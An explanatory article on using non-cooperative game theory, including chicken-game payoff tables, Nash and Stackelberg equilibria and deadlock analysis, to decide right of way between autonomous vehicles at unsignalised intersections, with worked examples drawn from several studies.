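# Non-cooperative games for deciding right of way between autonomous vehicles at intersections

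## What vehicles compete for at an intersection, and how a game describes it

At an unsignalised intersection, which has no traffic lights, drivers or autonomous vehicles must decide among themselves who has right of way, the claim to pass before another vehicle. This is easy when one car arrives well ahead of the other. It is harder when two cars would reach the middle at the same moment if neither slowed down, because each is trying to cross without delay while avoiding a collision. Engineers who write software for autonomous vehicles need a rule for deciding such cases, and many take it from game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices whose results also depend on what others choose.

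Cars at an intersection compete to use a patch of road for a few seconds. *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management* (Qin, Ji and colleagues, 2024) counts 32 points on a standard four-way crossing where the paths of motor vehicles meet. Paths merge at eight, divide at eight and cross at sixteen, and twelve of the sixteen crossing points involve a left turn. Two cars whose paths share no such point, such as two cars going straight in opposite directions, can use the intersection together. Otherwise one has to wait until the other has cleared the shared point.

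More than a quarter of fatal crashes in the United States happen at intersections or in connection with them, and about half of those happen at intersections with neither lights nor signs, according to official figures that Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) cite in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*. They also note that if all the vehicles drive too cautiously, the result can be deadlock, where every vehicle waits for another and none crosses.

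### The rules of the road and their gaps

Human drivers resolve most of these encounters with a few rules, applied in order. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, teaches that the first vehicle to stop goes first. If two arrive together, the one on the right goes first. If two face each other and one wants to turn left, the one going straight goes first. NHTSA also advises drivers who feel unsafe to let the others go, whatever the order.

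Priority to the right is the default in many places. Under the Code of Virginia's section *Right-of-way at uncontrolled intersections, generally*, the driver on the left must yield when two vehicles arrive at about the same time. Section 21800 of the California Vehicle Code adds a duty to yield to any vehicle that has already entered from the other road. France calls priority to the right *priorité à droite*, and The Connexion's *France's priorité à droite rule* traces its adoption in much of continental Europe to a 1926 convention in Paris.

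These laws mostly create duties to yield, which don't guarantee other drivers a clear road. *Four Way Stops*, from the Harford County Sheriff's Office, explains that Maryland law specifies whom a driver must yield to but gives nobody a right to go. Under the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic*, a driver who must give way may not move on if that might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. A driver with priority still has to guess whether the driver on the left has noticed and will comply.

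The ladder also covers some cases badly or not at all. One problem is what counts as "the same time". In *Who Has the Right of Way?*, the law professor Shea Denning sets out North Carolina's test, which goes back to a 1971 case. Two vehicles arrive at approximately the same time if the driver on the left, given the distances and speeds, should reasonably fear a collision unless he waits. A fraction of a second does not decide the matter. A court can apply this standard after a crash, but it is awkward for two computers that each measure the arrival times with their own sensors and may get different answers.

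The right-of-way rules also leave a gap when both cars stop. Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 1977) held that neither car then has priority, since the right-hand rule applies only to moving vehicles and no statute determines who may start. The drivers have to communicate with each other, and if neither does and they collide, they share the blame equally.

The best-known gap in the rule of yielding to the right appears when four cars arrive at once, one on each arm. The southern car must yield to the eastern one, the eastern to the northern, the northern to the western, and the western to the southern, so the rule doesn't determine who goes first. This happens, Li and colleagues explain, because the relation "goes before" is not transitive, so knowing that A goes before B and B before C does not settle the order of A and C. They warn that in such cycles either no car enters or all of them get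 stuck in the middle.

No written law covers this case, according to Manitoba Public Insurance's *Four-Way Stops*, so the Canadian insurer teaches its students to be patient and use courteous hand signals. The German driving school 123fahrschule, in *Grundregel Vorfahrt und Verkehrsregelungen* (2023), gives a more definite procedure in which one driver must give up priority and make a clear hand signal to the car on the left. If the southern driver does this, the western car crosses first. The northern car then has nobody on its right and follows, the eastern car goes next, and the southern car leaves last. The driver who gives up priority waits longest, so each of the four has a reason to hope that another will do it.

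### Players, actions, payoffs and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs. At an intersection, the players are vehicles or their drivers. An action may be as coarse as "go" or "stop" or as fine as a rate of acceleration. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, and it depends on the other players' actions as well as the player's own. Researchers also call it reward or utility, or cost when they reverse the sign.

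The choice of payoffs affects the game's result. Qin and colleagues reviewed 88 articles, published between 2005 and 2023, that apply game theory to intersections, most of them unsignalised. The payoffs most often included efficiency, measured by delay, queue length or speed. Studies usually measured safety by something like the time left before two vehicles would collide, and few counted comfort or fuel. Payoffs can also differ between drivers, since a minute matters more to someone catching a flight than to someone going shopping.

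A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given action of the other. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own action alone; in other words, every action in the set is a best response to the rest. If u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs of two players, the pair (a, b) is an equilibrium when

u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(x, b) for every action x of player 1, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, y) for every action y of player 2.

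A player can pick a single action, which is a pure strategy, or choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities, which is a mixed strategy. John Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium when mixed strategies are allowed, though there may be more than one.

In a normal-form game, the players choose at the same time, and a table of payoffs describes the game. In a Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game, one player commits to an action first. The follower observes this action and gives its best response, which the leader anticipates when choosing its action.

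Level-k reasoning assumes that players think a limited number of steps ahead instead of reasoning all the way to an equilibrium. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, which varies by study. A level-1 player best responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on. If level-0 drivers always go, for example, then level-1 drivers stop and level-2 drivers go. A driver's choice therefore depends on which level it believes the other driver to be.

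### What makes the game non-cooperative

A game between drivers is non-cooperative when nobody can hold them to an agreement, whether or not they are hostile. Nash assumed that each participant in such a game acts independently, without collaboration or communication. In cooperative games, by contrast, players can form coalitions and an umpire enforces their agreements. Qin and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of game by whether contracts are binding. By that standard, two connected and autonomous vehicles (CAVs), which drive themselves and exchange data by radio, can broadcast their positions and speeds and still be playing a non-cooperative game, as long as neither can enforce a promise from the other. Drivers also seldom meet the same stranger twice, so a promise to yield next time is not worth much.

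Under these conditions, an arrangement holds only if the players keep to it out of self-interest. A Nash equilibrium is such an arrangement, because once both players expect it, neither has a reason to break it.

With a central manager, the vehicles no longer decide who goes first. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* outlines a scheme in which each vehicle requests a time slot, and a computer at the intersection confirms the slot if it is free or proposes another. This cuts travel times substantially, but the manager handles requests one at a time in the order they arrive. An auction can instead give the intersection to the vehicle that values it most, but it requires more complex computation and a payment system. All such schemes need most vehicles on the road to have automation and radio links, which Li and colleagues did not expect in the near to medium term.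 They expected autonomous cars to share the road with human drivers in the meantime, and such a car has to make its own decision.

### One payoff table and its three equilibria

Two cars, A and B, approach a crossing at right angles and arrive together. Each can go or stop. In every cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −100, −100 | 0, −5 |
| **A stops** | −5, 0 | −6, −6 |

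In this illustrative example, a car that crosses without delay loses nothing, and a car that waits for the other loses 5. If both stop, each loses 6, because both have waited and still have to cross. If both go, they collide. Game theorists call this a chicken game, in which each player does best by going while the other yields, and worst if both go.

If B goes, A gets −100 by going and −5 by stopping, so its best response is to stop. If B stops, A gets 0 by going and −6 by stopping, so its best response is to go. The same holds for B, so the game has two pure equilibria, "A goes, B stops" and "B goes, A stops". The other two cells are unstable because either car would gain by switching.

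There is also a mixed equilibrium. A car will randomise only if going and stopping give it the same payoff on average, because otherwise it would simply take the better one. Let p be the probability that the other car goes. Then:

- going pays −100p + 0(1 − p) = −100p
- stopping pays −5p − 6(1 − p) = −6 + p

Going and stopping have equal expected payoffs when 101p = 6, so p = 6/101, or about 6%. If both cars go with this probability, both go in (6/101)² of meetings, about 0.35%, and both stop in (95/101)², about 88%. Exactly one goes in the remaining 11% or so, which is the only desirable outcome. Each car's average payoff is −5.94, worse than the −5 that the car giving way gets in a pure equilibrium.

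A single meeting flatters the arrangement, too. Suppose that cars which have both stopped simply try again with the same odds. It then takes nearly nine rounds on average before anyone moves, and about 3% of the meetings end in a crash. (A stricter analysis would also change the −6, since its value would depend on the rounds still to come.)

A heavier penalty for crashing does not solve this problem. With −1,000 in place of −100, each car goes with probability 6/1001, and collisions almost vanish, but both cars stop in nearly 99% of meetings, leaving them deadlocked. A lecture on algorithmic game theory by Roth (2017), in *NETS 412*, uses a simpler version of the table, where going alone earns 1, stopping always earns 0 and a crash earns −100. There each car goes with probability 1/101, lower than 6/101 mainly because a car loses less by stopping when the other car also stops.

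### Why two good equilibria are the central difficulty

Both pure equilibria avoid the crash and have the lowest total cost in the table, 5. But the table gives no reason to prefer one over the other, because swapping the names A and B leaves it unchanged.

Nash called a game solvable if players can each take their part from a different equilibrium and still end up in an equilibrium. The intersection game is not solvable in this sense. If A plays its part of the equilibrium in which A goes, while B plays its part of the one in which B goes, they collide. If each plays its part of the equilibrium that favours the other, both wait at the line. Both outcomes are possible even if each car is rational and knows that the other is too. Nash noted that in one of his own examples, where the two players also preferred different equilibria, empirical tests showed a tendency towards one of them. Something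 other than the equilibrium condition must have guided those players.

The problem is worse for machines than for people, because two identical cars running the same software, with nothing to tell them apart, will make each choice with the same probability. Nash also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in which interchangeable players use the same strategy, and in this table that is the mixed one. It is the only equilibrium open to the two cars, and in it they usually both wait.

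The two cars need a signal from outside the payoff table that both can see. *Game Theory* (2013), a textbook from Cambridge University Press, uses the traffic light as its example of an outside factor that links the players' choices. If a light shows green to A half of the time and to B the other half, each car averages −2.5. Neither gains by disobeying, because going on red would cause a crash and stopping on green would mean waiting while the other car is also stopped. Two cars could reach the same average with a binding contract in which the one that goes first pays the other 2.5, a kind of solution studied in cooperative game theory. Without a light or an enforceable contract, the order of arrival and the position on the right can serve as the signal.

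### How an agreed leader settles it

Suppose A is the leader, perhaps because it arrived first, and B knows this. A predicts B's best response to each of its moves. If A goes, B's best response is to stop, and A gets 0. If A stops, B's best response is to go, and A gets −5. So A goes and B stops. The payoffs in the table are unchanged, but the equilibrium in which A stops and B goes is eliminated, as is the mixed one, so a crash or a double stop is no longer an equilibrium outcome. B is no worse off than in the original equilibrium in which A goes, and better off than under randomisation.

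This works only if B can see A's commitment, and on a real road B sees it late. Li and colleagues therefore assume that a follower cannot observe the leader's current action and uses maximin, choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the table, the worst outcome is −100 for a car that goes and −6 for a car that stops, so the maximin follower stops. The leader expects this and goes, and the result is the same cell as before. Human drivers show commitment more crudely, by moving. In its *Driver's Handbook*, Manitoba Public Insurance advises the driver whose turn it is to roll slowly forward to show an intention to proceed, and Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, list creeping forward among the implicit signals that an autonomous vehicle must learn to interpret.

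The more fragile condition is that both cars agree on who leads. If both act as leader, both go, and each gets −100. If both act as follower, both stop, and they are back in the position for which the Austrian court found no rule. With the payoffs in the table, a leader should go only if the chance that the other car also goes is below 6/101, the same 6% as in the mixed equilibrium. Above that, it should yield even if it has the right of way. NHTSA's advice to let the other traffic go when in doubt is essentially the same policy without the number. It is sound for one driver but produces a standstill when both follow it.

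Four cars can agree on who leads in every pair and still all wait. Each car leads the neighbour on its left and follows the neighbour on its right, and a follower must stop, so if all four obey, none of them goes. This is not an equilibrium of the game in the table, because any one car would do better by going if it were certain that the other three would stay put, and each of the other three could reason in the same way.

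## Stop or go: payoff matrices for connected vehicles

Software can fall into the same deadlock as the four drivers who each wait for a neighbour. This happened when researchers gave simulated cars payoff tables with two actions, stop and go. Other researchers moved the game to a roadside computer, which computes an equilibrium and sends each connected car its part.

### Decision matrices for simulated drivers

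*Behaviour Based on Decision Matrices for a Coordination Between Agents in Urban Traffic Simulation* (René Mandiau and colleagues, 2008) uses matrices to control the simulated drivers in ARCHISIM, a traffic simulator from the French transport research institute INRETS. The team wanted to imitate human drivers, who have no radio link and often bend the highway code. *Cas des Intersections en Simulation Comportementale de Trafic Routier*, by much the same team (Champion, Auberlet and colleagues), gives the numbers.

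Each simulated car begins by estimating who has priority over whom, based on the highway code and on speeds, positions and waiting times. For cars A and B there are four possibilities: A has priority, B has it, neither does because their paths do not conflict, or both do. The last case is common. For example, when two cars face each other and both want to turn left, the French rule of priority to the right gives each priority over the other.

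Each possibility has its own table. This is the one for a conflict in which A has priority, with A's payoff first:

| | B goes | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −1, −6 | 2, 0 |
| **A stops** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both cars go, the one that should have yielded gets the larger penalty. The game is still chicken, and both "A goes, B stops" and "A stops, B goes" are equilibria.

The team had each car add up its own payoffs for each action and take the action with the larger sum, ignoring other cars' payoffs, instead of computing equilibria. They argued that drivers see only their own surroundings and may not be playing the same game, and that searching for equilibria takes computing time. Their rule gives the same choice a car would make if it thought the other equally likely to go or stop. The payoff for stopping is always 0, so a car goes if its sum for going is positive. A's sum is −1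 + 2 = 1, so it goes, and B's is −6 + 1 = −5, so it stops.

When both cars have priority, the designers break the tie manually by setting the collision payoff to 0 for one car and −6 for the other. This works only if the cars agree on which of them gets which payoff.

With three cars, each car adds up its payoffs from its pairings with the other two. Six priority relations are possible among the three cars, and each may or may not hold, which gives 64 cases. The team tuned the payoffs until only 6 of these ended in deadlock.

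These six cases follow from the tables. A car that must yield to another gets −5 from that pairing by going and at most 2 from the remaining one, so it stops. All three stop only if each must yield to one of the others, which means that A goes before B, B before C, and C before A, or the reverse. There are exactly six such cases if the double-priority table favours cars in a fixed order. Two are plain cycles, and the other four include at least one pair in which both cars have priority. No collision occurs in any of the 64 cases, because at least one car in every conflicting pair stops. A crash requires two cars to disagree about priority, which can happen when a new car approaches.

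ARCHISIM uses impatience to break deadlocks. The cars replay the game at every simulation step, and a car that judges it has waited too long declares priority over the others.

Champion and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulation of a real junction in Reggio Calabria, Italy, where 816 vehicles an hour arrived from the south, 685 from the north, 428 from the east and 26 from the west. The simulated flows came reasonably close to the counts on the three busy arms, and the cars resolved every conflict. The test was fairly easy, though, because road signs at the junction settled many of the priorities in advance.

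### Why deadlocks multiply with more cars

Li and colleagues report that the stop/go approach performs much worse when more cars meet. With six vehicles, almost half of the simulation runs ended in deadlock. They blame the small number of actions and payoffs that don't depend on how the vehicles move.

The cycles alone explain part of it. Suppose that every car conflicts with every other and a coin toss decides priority in each pair. A car can go at once only if it has priority over all the others. The chance that one of n cars does is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 75% for three cars, 50% for four and about 19% for six, so six cars would all begin by waiting in about 81% of cases. Real priorities are less random, because a car that arrives well ahead of the rest usually has priority over all of them, but the risk that every car waits still rises with the number of cars.

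Deadlocks can also form in the middle of the crossing. Doniec, Espié and colleagues (2006), in *Traffic Simulation at Junction*, found that these became rapidly more frequent in ARCHISIM as traffic grew. In one example, three cars in the middle of the junction are held up, directly or indirectly, by a fourth that is about to turn left. A fifth car comes from the south and has priority over the fourth. By the payoff tables it should go, because the payoff for going depends on who has priority, not on whether the road beyond is clear. But it would have to stop behind one of the three, across the path of the fourth, and then none of the five could move.

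The remedy was to make the simulated drivers look ahead. Before playing the game, each driver lists which cars are blocking which, adds the effects of its own possible move, and works out when each car could next advance. If going would leave it stuck for good, it rules out "go". *Multi-Agent Coordination and Anticipation Model to Design a Road Traffic Simulation Tool*, by Doniec, Espié and colleagues, describes a later test at an intersection without signals, with flows of up to 800 vehicles an hour on each arm. As traffic increased, deadlocks rose from 0 to 35 per simulated hour without the look-ahead but stayed close to zero with it. Since the rest of the mechanism was unchanged, this is good evidence that the missing information about motion was a large part of the problem.

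Limiting cars to two actions wastes time even when nobody gets stuck. A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) that brakes to a halt at 3 m/s² and immediately accelerates back at 2 m/s² loses a little over 4 seconds. If it only needed to arrive half a second later, it could have slowed slightly instead. Replaying the game at every step reduces the delay, because a car can change from "stop" to "go" before it has halted, but the car still alternates between braking and accelerating when a small, steady change of speed would do.

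### A game solved at the roadside

Connected cars can report their speeds and positions, so payoffs can be calculated from their actual motion. *Agent-Based Game Theory Modeling for Driverless Vehicles at Intersections* (Rakha, Zohdy and Kamalanathsharma, Virginia Tech, 2013) simulated four automated cars, one on each arm, that dealt with a "manager agent" at the intersection. In 1,000 runs with random variation, the system cut total delay by an average of 35 seconds, or about 70%, compared with a four-way stop, which implies a drop from roughly 50 seconds to 15.

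*An Intersection Game-Theory-Based Traffic Control Algorithm in a Connected Vehicle Environment* (Elhenawy, Elbery, Hassan and Rakha, 2015) bases its control algorithm directly on the chicken game. The cars have cooperative adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed using data from other vehicles, and they send their current speeds and locations to a central agent. The model assumes that the cars then obey the Nash equilibrium of the game. The algorithm is fast enough to run in real time. In simulation, it reduced travel time by an average of 49% and delay by 89% compared with an all-way stop.

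The two percentages differ because travel time includes the time a car would need on an empty road, which no algorithm can remove. If both averages describe the same trips, delay made up about 55% of the travel time under the stop signs and about 12% of the shorter travel time under the algorithm. An all-way stop is also an easy baseline to beat, since it forces every car to halt, even when no other car is at the intersection. Any system that knows where the cars are could avoid those unnecessary halts, even without a game.

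A model from the University of Akron, in *Intersection Control and Delay Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles Flows* (2020), shows in detail how a roadside unit can turn speeds and positions into payoffs. The unit divides each car's distance from the conflict point, where the two paths meet, by its speed, and so gets two arrival times, T₁ and T₂. It then calculates a safety margin Δt, which consists of the time needed to clear the conflict area, the braking time and 0.034 seconds for delays in communication and machinery. For cars of ordinary size travelling at 10 metres per second on a dry, level road, Δt comes to about 1.5 seconds. If the arrival times differ by more than this, neither car has to slow down. Otherwise one must give way, and if car 1 goes first, car 2 loses

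T₁ + Δt − T₂.

The model uses this delay as the payoff, so a smaller number is better.

Suppose that two cars must arrive at least 1.5 seconds apart, and car 1 would arrive 1 second before car 2. Car 2 loses 0.5 seconds if car 1 goes first, while car 1 loses 2.5 seconds if car 2 goes first. The Akron model settles such conflicts by giving right of way to the car on the right. If that is car 2, the total delay is 2 seconds longer than if car 1 had gone first.

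The rule also leaves the cars with no strategic choice. The rows and columns of the Akron table are the movements straight on, left and right. Each passenger's destination determines the movement, so the table only lists the delay for each combination. The Akron paper classifies the game as cooperative because the vehicles exchange information to reduce delay. In its simulations, delay was 65% lower than at a roundabout and 84% lower than at a four-way intersection with traffic lights.

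### How much two selfish cars lose

*Competitive and cooperative behaviour analysis of connected and autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compares selfish and cooperative behaviour between two CAVs on crossing paths. Each car chooses from a finite list of driving strategies. In the selfish version, each car acts in its own interest and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, while in the cooperative version the two cars choose together.

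The selfish game provably always has at least one equilibrium in pure strategies, so the cars never need to randomise. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if and only if at least one car takes its "dominant strategy". In textbooks this means an action that is best whatever the other player does, and the simple chicken table has none. The result makes more sense if the term here means the strategy a car would follow with the road to itself. If both cars were slower than that, at least one could usually speed up without danger, so the pair would not be an equilibrium. One car therefore crosses unhindered and the other fits in behind it.

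This picture also helps explain their other results. There can be more than two equilibria, but each car can get at most two different payoffs from them, presumably one for going first and one for going second. The best cooperative solution is always an equilibrium, since leaving a larger gap than safety requires would help neither car.

So two selfish cars do as well as cooperative ones unless they end up in the wrong equilibrium. In the example with the 1.5-second margin, the total delay is 0.5 seconds in the better order and 2.5 in the worse one, so the loss is 2 seconds, or twice the difference in arrival times. The loss is zero when the cars would arrive together, because either order then causes the same delay, and it rises to nearly 3 seconds when they would arrive almost 1.5 seconds apart. The bigger danger is that the cars do not settle on either order, like the two that randomise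 in the chicken table.

Wang and colleagues extended their analysis to more than two cars and used their results to design a faster branch-and-bound search method, which discards whole groups of strategies that cannot contain the solution. Their numerical experiments suggest that this method is fast enough for decisions on the road.

### Platoons first, then a game over speed

Wei, Mashayekhy and Papineau argue in *Intersection Management for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* that the 2015 chicken-game algorithm is inadequate for a busy intersection because its game involves only two cars. Their system has two layers. A central controller sorts approaching traffic into platoons, groups of vehicles that cross in the same time slot. Inside the intersection, pairs of cars play a game to choose their speeds whenever their computers predict a collision.

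The controller starts with the lane that carries the most traffic and adds other lanes until the group nears the intersection's capacity. In an example with eight lanes, this produces three platoons, with 15, 15 and 7 vehicles per unit of time. A platoon may contain lanes that cross each other, as one of these three does. Grouping the lanes so that none conflict would take four time slots of two lanes each. A standard optimisation then divides a 120-second cycle among the platoons, within a minimum and a maximum time for each, to let as many vehicles through as possible. Platoon formation is a cooperative game in the paper's terms, but the cars follow the controller's signals, much as they would follow a traffic light.

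The second layer handles the remaining conflicts. Each of the two cars can slow down by a fixed amount, keep its speed or speed up by the same amount. If they would still collide, both receive a payoff of minus infinity. If a car slows down, its payoff falls by the extra time it needs to cross the intersection. A car that speeds up and would eventually hit the one in front receives −H/t, where t is the time until the crash and H is a constant, so a later crash carries a smaller penalty.

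In the paper's worked example, car B travels at speed 3 behind car A, which travels at 2. Another car is 2 units ahead of A, also travelling at 2. The intersection is 5 units long, and H is 10. If B slows to 2, it needs 5/2 time units to cross instead of 5/3, so it loses 5/6. If A speeds up to 3, it would hit the car in front after 2 time units, so its payoff is −10/2 = −5.

| | B slows down | B keeps its speed | B speeds up |
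|---|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | −∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ |
| **A keeps its speed** | 0, −5/6 | −∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ |
| **A speeds up** | −5, −5/6 | −5, 0 | −∞, −∞ |

The game has two equilibria. In one, A keeps its speed and B slows down, and in the other, A speeds up and B keeps its speed. Each car does better in the equilibrium where the other one adjusts. Wei and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the higher total payoff, in which B slows down. Its total is −5/6, compared with −5 for the other.

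This rule is simple, but it fails when two cars cross in mirror-image positions, because both equilibria then have the same sum. It also fails when a car can speed up without catching the one ahead, because that car's payoff is then plus infinity and adding up the payoffs no longer ranks the outcomes.

The simulated intersection measured 25 by 25 metres, and cars approached it at 20 to 50 miles per hour. The researchers ran ten experiments of 20 rounds each. In light traffic, about 430 vehicles per lane got through in each round, compared with about 180 under traffic lights. In heavy traffic, the system improved on the lights by a factor of about 1.43. Fewer than 0.15% of the predicted accidents still happened in light and heavy traffic, and fewer than 0.38% in jams.

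The researchers also tested the same speed game with platoons that contained no conflicting lanes. These improved only marginally on the traffic lights, so the gain in throughput seems to come mainly from how the controller groups the lanes. The speed game is meant to prevent the collisions that this grouping makes possible, but some still occur. A share of 0.15% is about one crash for every 670 predicted, and 0.38% is about one for every 260. With hundreds of vehicles crossing in each round, either rate would be far too high for a real road. The game also involves only two cars at a time, and Wei and colleagues left games with more players to future work.

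### What the game adds to direct optimisation

A central agent that every car obeys may not need a game, because it could calculate the schedule with the least total delay and send that to the cars. The 2013 manager agent comes close to doing this, and Rakha and colleagues describe it as a heuristic optimisation algorithm within a game-theory framework.

For two cars, playing the game can give the same schedule as an optimiser. In Wang and colleagues' model, the best cooperative solution is always one of the equilibria, so an agent that picks the equilibrium with the lowest total cost picks that solution. In the worked example with cars A and B, the chosen equilibrium also has the highest sum of payoffs in the table.

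The best argument for using an equilibrium is that cars have less reason to deviate from it. Qin and colleagues point out that most traffic management aims at the best overall result, so a vehicle may have to wait for the benefit of others without compensation. Its owner might then prefer software that ignores the instruction to wait. Suppose an optimiser tells a car to accelerate hard through the intersection. The car loses 2 in fuel and comfort, but each of the six cars behind it gains 0.5, so the group gains 1 overall. The car can safely ignore the instruction and avoid the loss. An agent that considers only equilibria would not propose this plan. Its schedule would be slightly worse if every car complied with either plan, but each car would have a reason to follow it.

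This matters most when vehicles belong to different owners and run different software, and nobody can force them to comply. It also depends on whether the payoffs in the table match what the owners care about, which the agent may not know. If the agent asks the cars, the owners have a reason to make them exaggerate.

The simulations do not test this advantage, because the 2015 study assumes that the cars obey, and the cars in the two-layer system follow the controller's signals. A direct test would compare the game with an optimiser that has the same data, and would let cars ignore instructions when they would benefit from doing so.

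The argument also has a gap, because a Nash equilibrium rules out gains from deviating only if the other car sticks to its part. Suppose the agent tells A to go and B to stop in the chicken table with payoffs of −100, −5 and −6. If B goes anyway and A does not react, they crash, so B should obey. But if B starts to move early enough for A to see that it will not stop, A's best response is to brake, and B gets 0 instead of −5.

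## Leader and follower: right-of-way rules in a Stackelberg game

A leader-follower game gives one car the advantage of moving first, so the designer has to choose which one. Li and colleagues use ordinary right-of-way rules to make that choice. They wanted to simulate traffic that behaves like human drivers, so that developers of autonomous vehicles could test their software before trying it on a road. Each simulated car chooses its own acceleration without a central manager or a radio link. The researchers suggest the same model could also help an autonomous car make decisions.

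### Four rules for choosing the leader

For each pair of cars, the model applies four rules in order and stops at the first one that picks a leader.

1. If both cars are inside the intersection, the one with less distance left to its exit leads.
2. If at most one car is inside, the one with less distance left to its entrance leads. Distance beyond the entrance counts as negative, so a car inside leads a car that is still outside.
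3. If distance does not settle it and the cars come from neighbouring arms, the car on the right leads.
4. If there is still no leader, a car going straight leads a car that is turning.

Drivers can't judge distances exactly, so the model treats a difference of half a metre or less as a tie. If two cars are still tied after the fourth rule, both act as followers. For example, two cars might face each other on single-lane roads, equally far from their entrances, with one turning left and the other right into the same lane. The third rule doesn't apply because the cars come from opposite arms, and the fourth doesn't apply because both are turning, so each car gives way to the other.

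The tolerance can also create a cycle where exact measurement would give a clear order. Suppose a southern car is 10 metres from its entrance, an eastern car 10.4 metres and a northern car 10.8 metres. The southern car leads the northern one because the gap of 0.8 metres exceeds the tolerance. The other two pairs are ties, so the rule of the right makes the eastern car lead the southern one and the northern car lead the eastern one, and each car has to yield to another.

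The published pseudocode checks one car against another and, if the first car is not the nearer one, goes on to the rule of the right. Read literally, this would make both cars leaders when the farther car is on the right. Li and colleagues state that at most one car in a pair can lead, so a program should compare the distances in both directions before it applies the rule of the right.

### How the two cars choose

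The follower plays maximin, because a car in this model sees what another car did in one time step only at the start of the next. Its action is

b\* = the b that maximises min over a of R_F(a, b),

where a and b are actions of the leader and the follower, and R_F is the follower's payoff. The leader knows that the follower reasons in this way. It can work out b\* and choose its best response:

a\* = the a that maximises R_L(a, b\*).

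Here the follower's action does not depend on what the leader does in the same step, so the leader benefits only from knowing that the other car will be cautious. In a textbook Stackelberg game, the leader benefits by influencing the follower's response through its own action.

Li and colleagues also considered a version in which the leader plays safe and the follower best responds. They point out that this is the same game with the names "leader" and "follower" swapped. They kept their original version because the car that arrives first usually has the right of way, and so should be the bolder one.

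A follower can enter the intersection before the leader has left it. If their paths barely conflict, driving in behind the leader may be the follower's safest action.

### What the cars are maximising

Each car follows a fixed path and chooses only its speed, between 0 and 5 metres per second (18 km/h). An action is a plan of two accelerations, one for each of the next two seconds. Each acceleration is −4, −2, 0 or 2 m/s², which gives 16 plans.

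The payoff at the end of each second is

100c + 5s + v,

where v is the car's own speed, c is a penalty for collision and s is a penalty for coming too close. The payoff of a plan is the payoff after one second plus 0.6 times the payoff after two.

The collision penalty depends on the collision zone, a rectangle of 6 by 2.4 metres around each car. If the two zones don't overlap, c is 0. Otherwise

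c = −(1 + overlap in square metres + ¼ × the product of the two speeds).

The penalty is therefore larger for faster and more direct collisions, and it is at least 100 points for even the slightest overlap. A car can earn at most 5 points a second from speed, so it never gains by accepting a predicted collision to save time.

The penalty s has the same form but uses a larger separation zone, which is 2.8 metres wide and starts 4 metres behind the car's centre. The zone extends 5 metres ahead of the centre if the car doing the calculation is the leader and 14 metres if it is the follower, so followers react to a conflict much earlier than leaders do.

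The cars use a receding horizon. Each carries out only the first acceleration of its plan, then recalculates the roles and payoffs one second later. The shortest horizon that makes sense in this model is two seconds, because a car's position after one second depends only on its current speed, and a change of acceleration first affects its position after two.

### One step in numbers

Suppose A and B approach on paths that cross at right angles. Each is 10 metres from the crossing point and travels at 3 metres per second, and A is the leader under the right-of-way rules. For simplicity, let each car choose among three of the 16 plans: brake to a halt, keep its current speed, or accelerate to 5 metres per second and hold that speed.

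After one second, both cars are 7 metres from the crossing point whatever they do. After two seconds, a car that braked is still 7 metres away, a car that held its speed is 4 metres away and a car that accelerated is 2 metres away. The collision zones overlap if neither car braked. These are B's payoffs as the follower, rounded to whole numbers:

| | A brakes | A holds | A accelerates | B's worst case |
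|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B brakes** | −71 | −71 | −71 | **−71** |
| **B holds** | −66 | −281 | −407 | −407 |
| **B accelerates** | −63 | −404 | −838 | −838 |

The −71 comes from the separation zones. With 14 metres of clearance ahead of each car, the zones overlap by 2.8 × 2.8 = 7.84 square metres in every case. B therefore loses 5 × (1 + 7.84) = 44.2 points a second, or 44.2 + 0.6 × 44.2 = 70.7 over two seconds. If both cars hold their speed, their collision zones overlap by 0.04 square metres, but the penalty is 100 × (1 + 0.04 + 9/4) = 329 points before the discount.

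B would do slightly better by going if it knew that A was about to brake. It doesn't know this, so it brakes, because braking has the better worst case.

A therefore expects B to be stopped 7 metres from the crossing point. Because A uses the shorter zones of a leader, it finds no overlap, and its payoff depends only on its own speed. Braking is worth 0 to A, holding its speed 3 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.8, and accelerating 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8, so A accelerates. The other 13 plans change neither car's choice. B stays where it is until A has cleared the crossing, and sets off again three seconds after it decided to brake.

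The example also shows how much A relies on B. If B's driver is distracted and holds 3 metres per second, A finds out after one second, when it is already travelling at 5 metres per second. That speed fixes A's position at the end of the next second, so the collision zones will overlap even if A brakes as hard as it can. The model's courtesy rule forbids any move that would cause a collision if everyone else kept their speed, but it checks only one second ahead, so it doesn't prevent this.

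If both cars acted as leader, each would predict that the other would brake, and both would accelerate into the crossing. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) deliberately set up this mismatch with their own controllers in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*.

### More than two cars

With several cars, each car plays a separate two-player game against every other car within 30 metres. It scores each of its plans by the plan's lowest value across these games, then chooses the plan with the highest score.

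Suppose a car leads one neighbour and follows another, and both games have the payoffs from the example. Accelerating is worth 8 against the first neighbour and −838 against the second, while braking is worth 0 and −71. The value of each action is the lower of its two payoffs, so the car brakes, since −71 is better than −838. A car generally goes first only if it leads every car whose path conflicts with its own.

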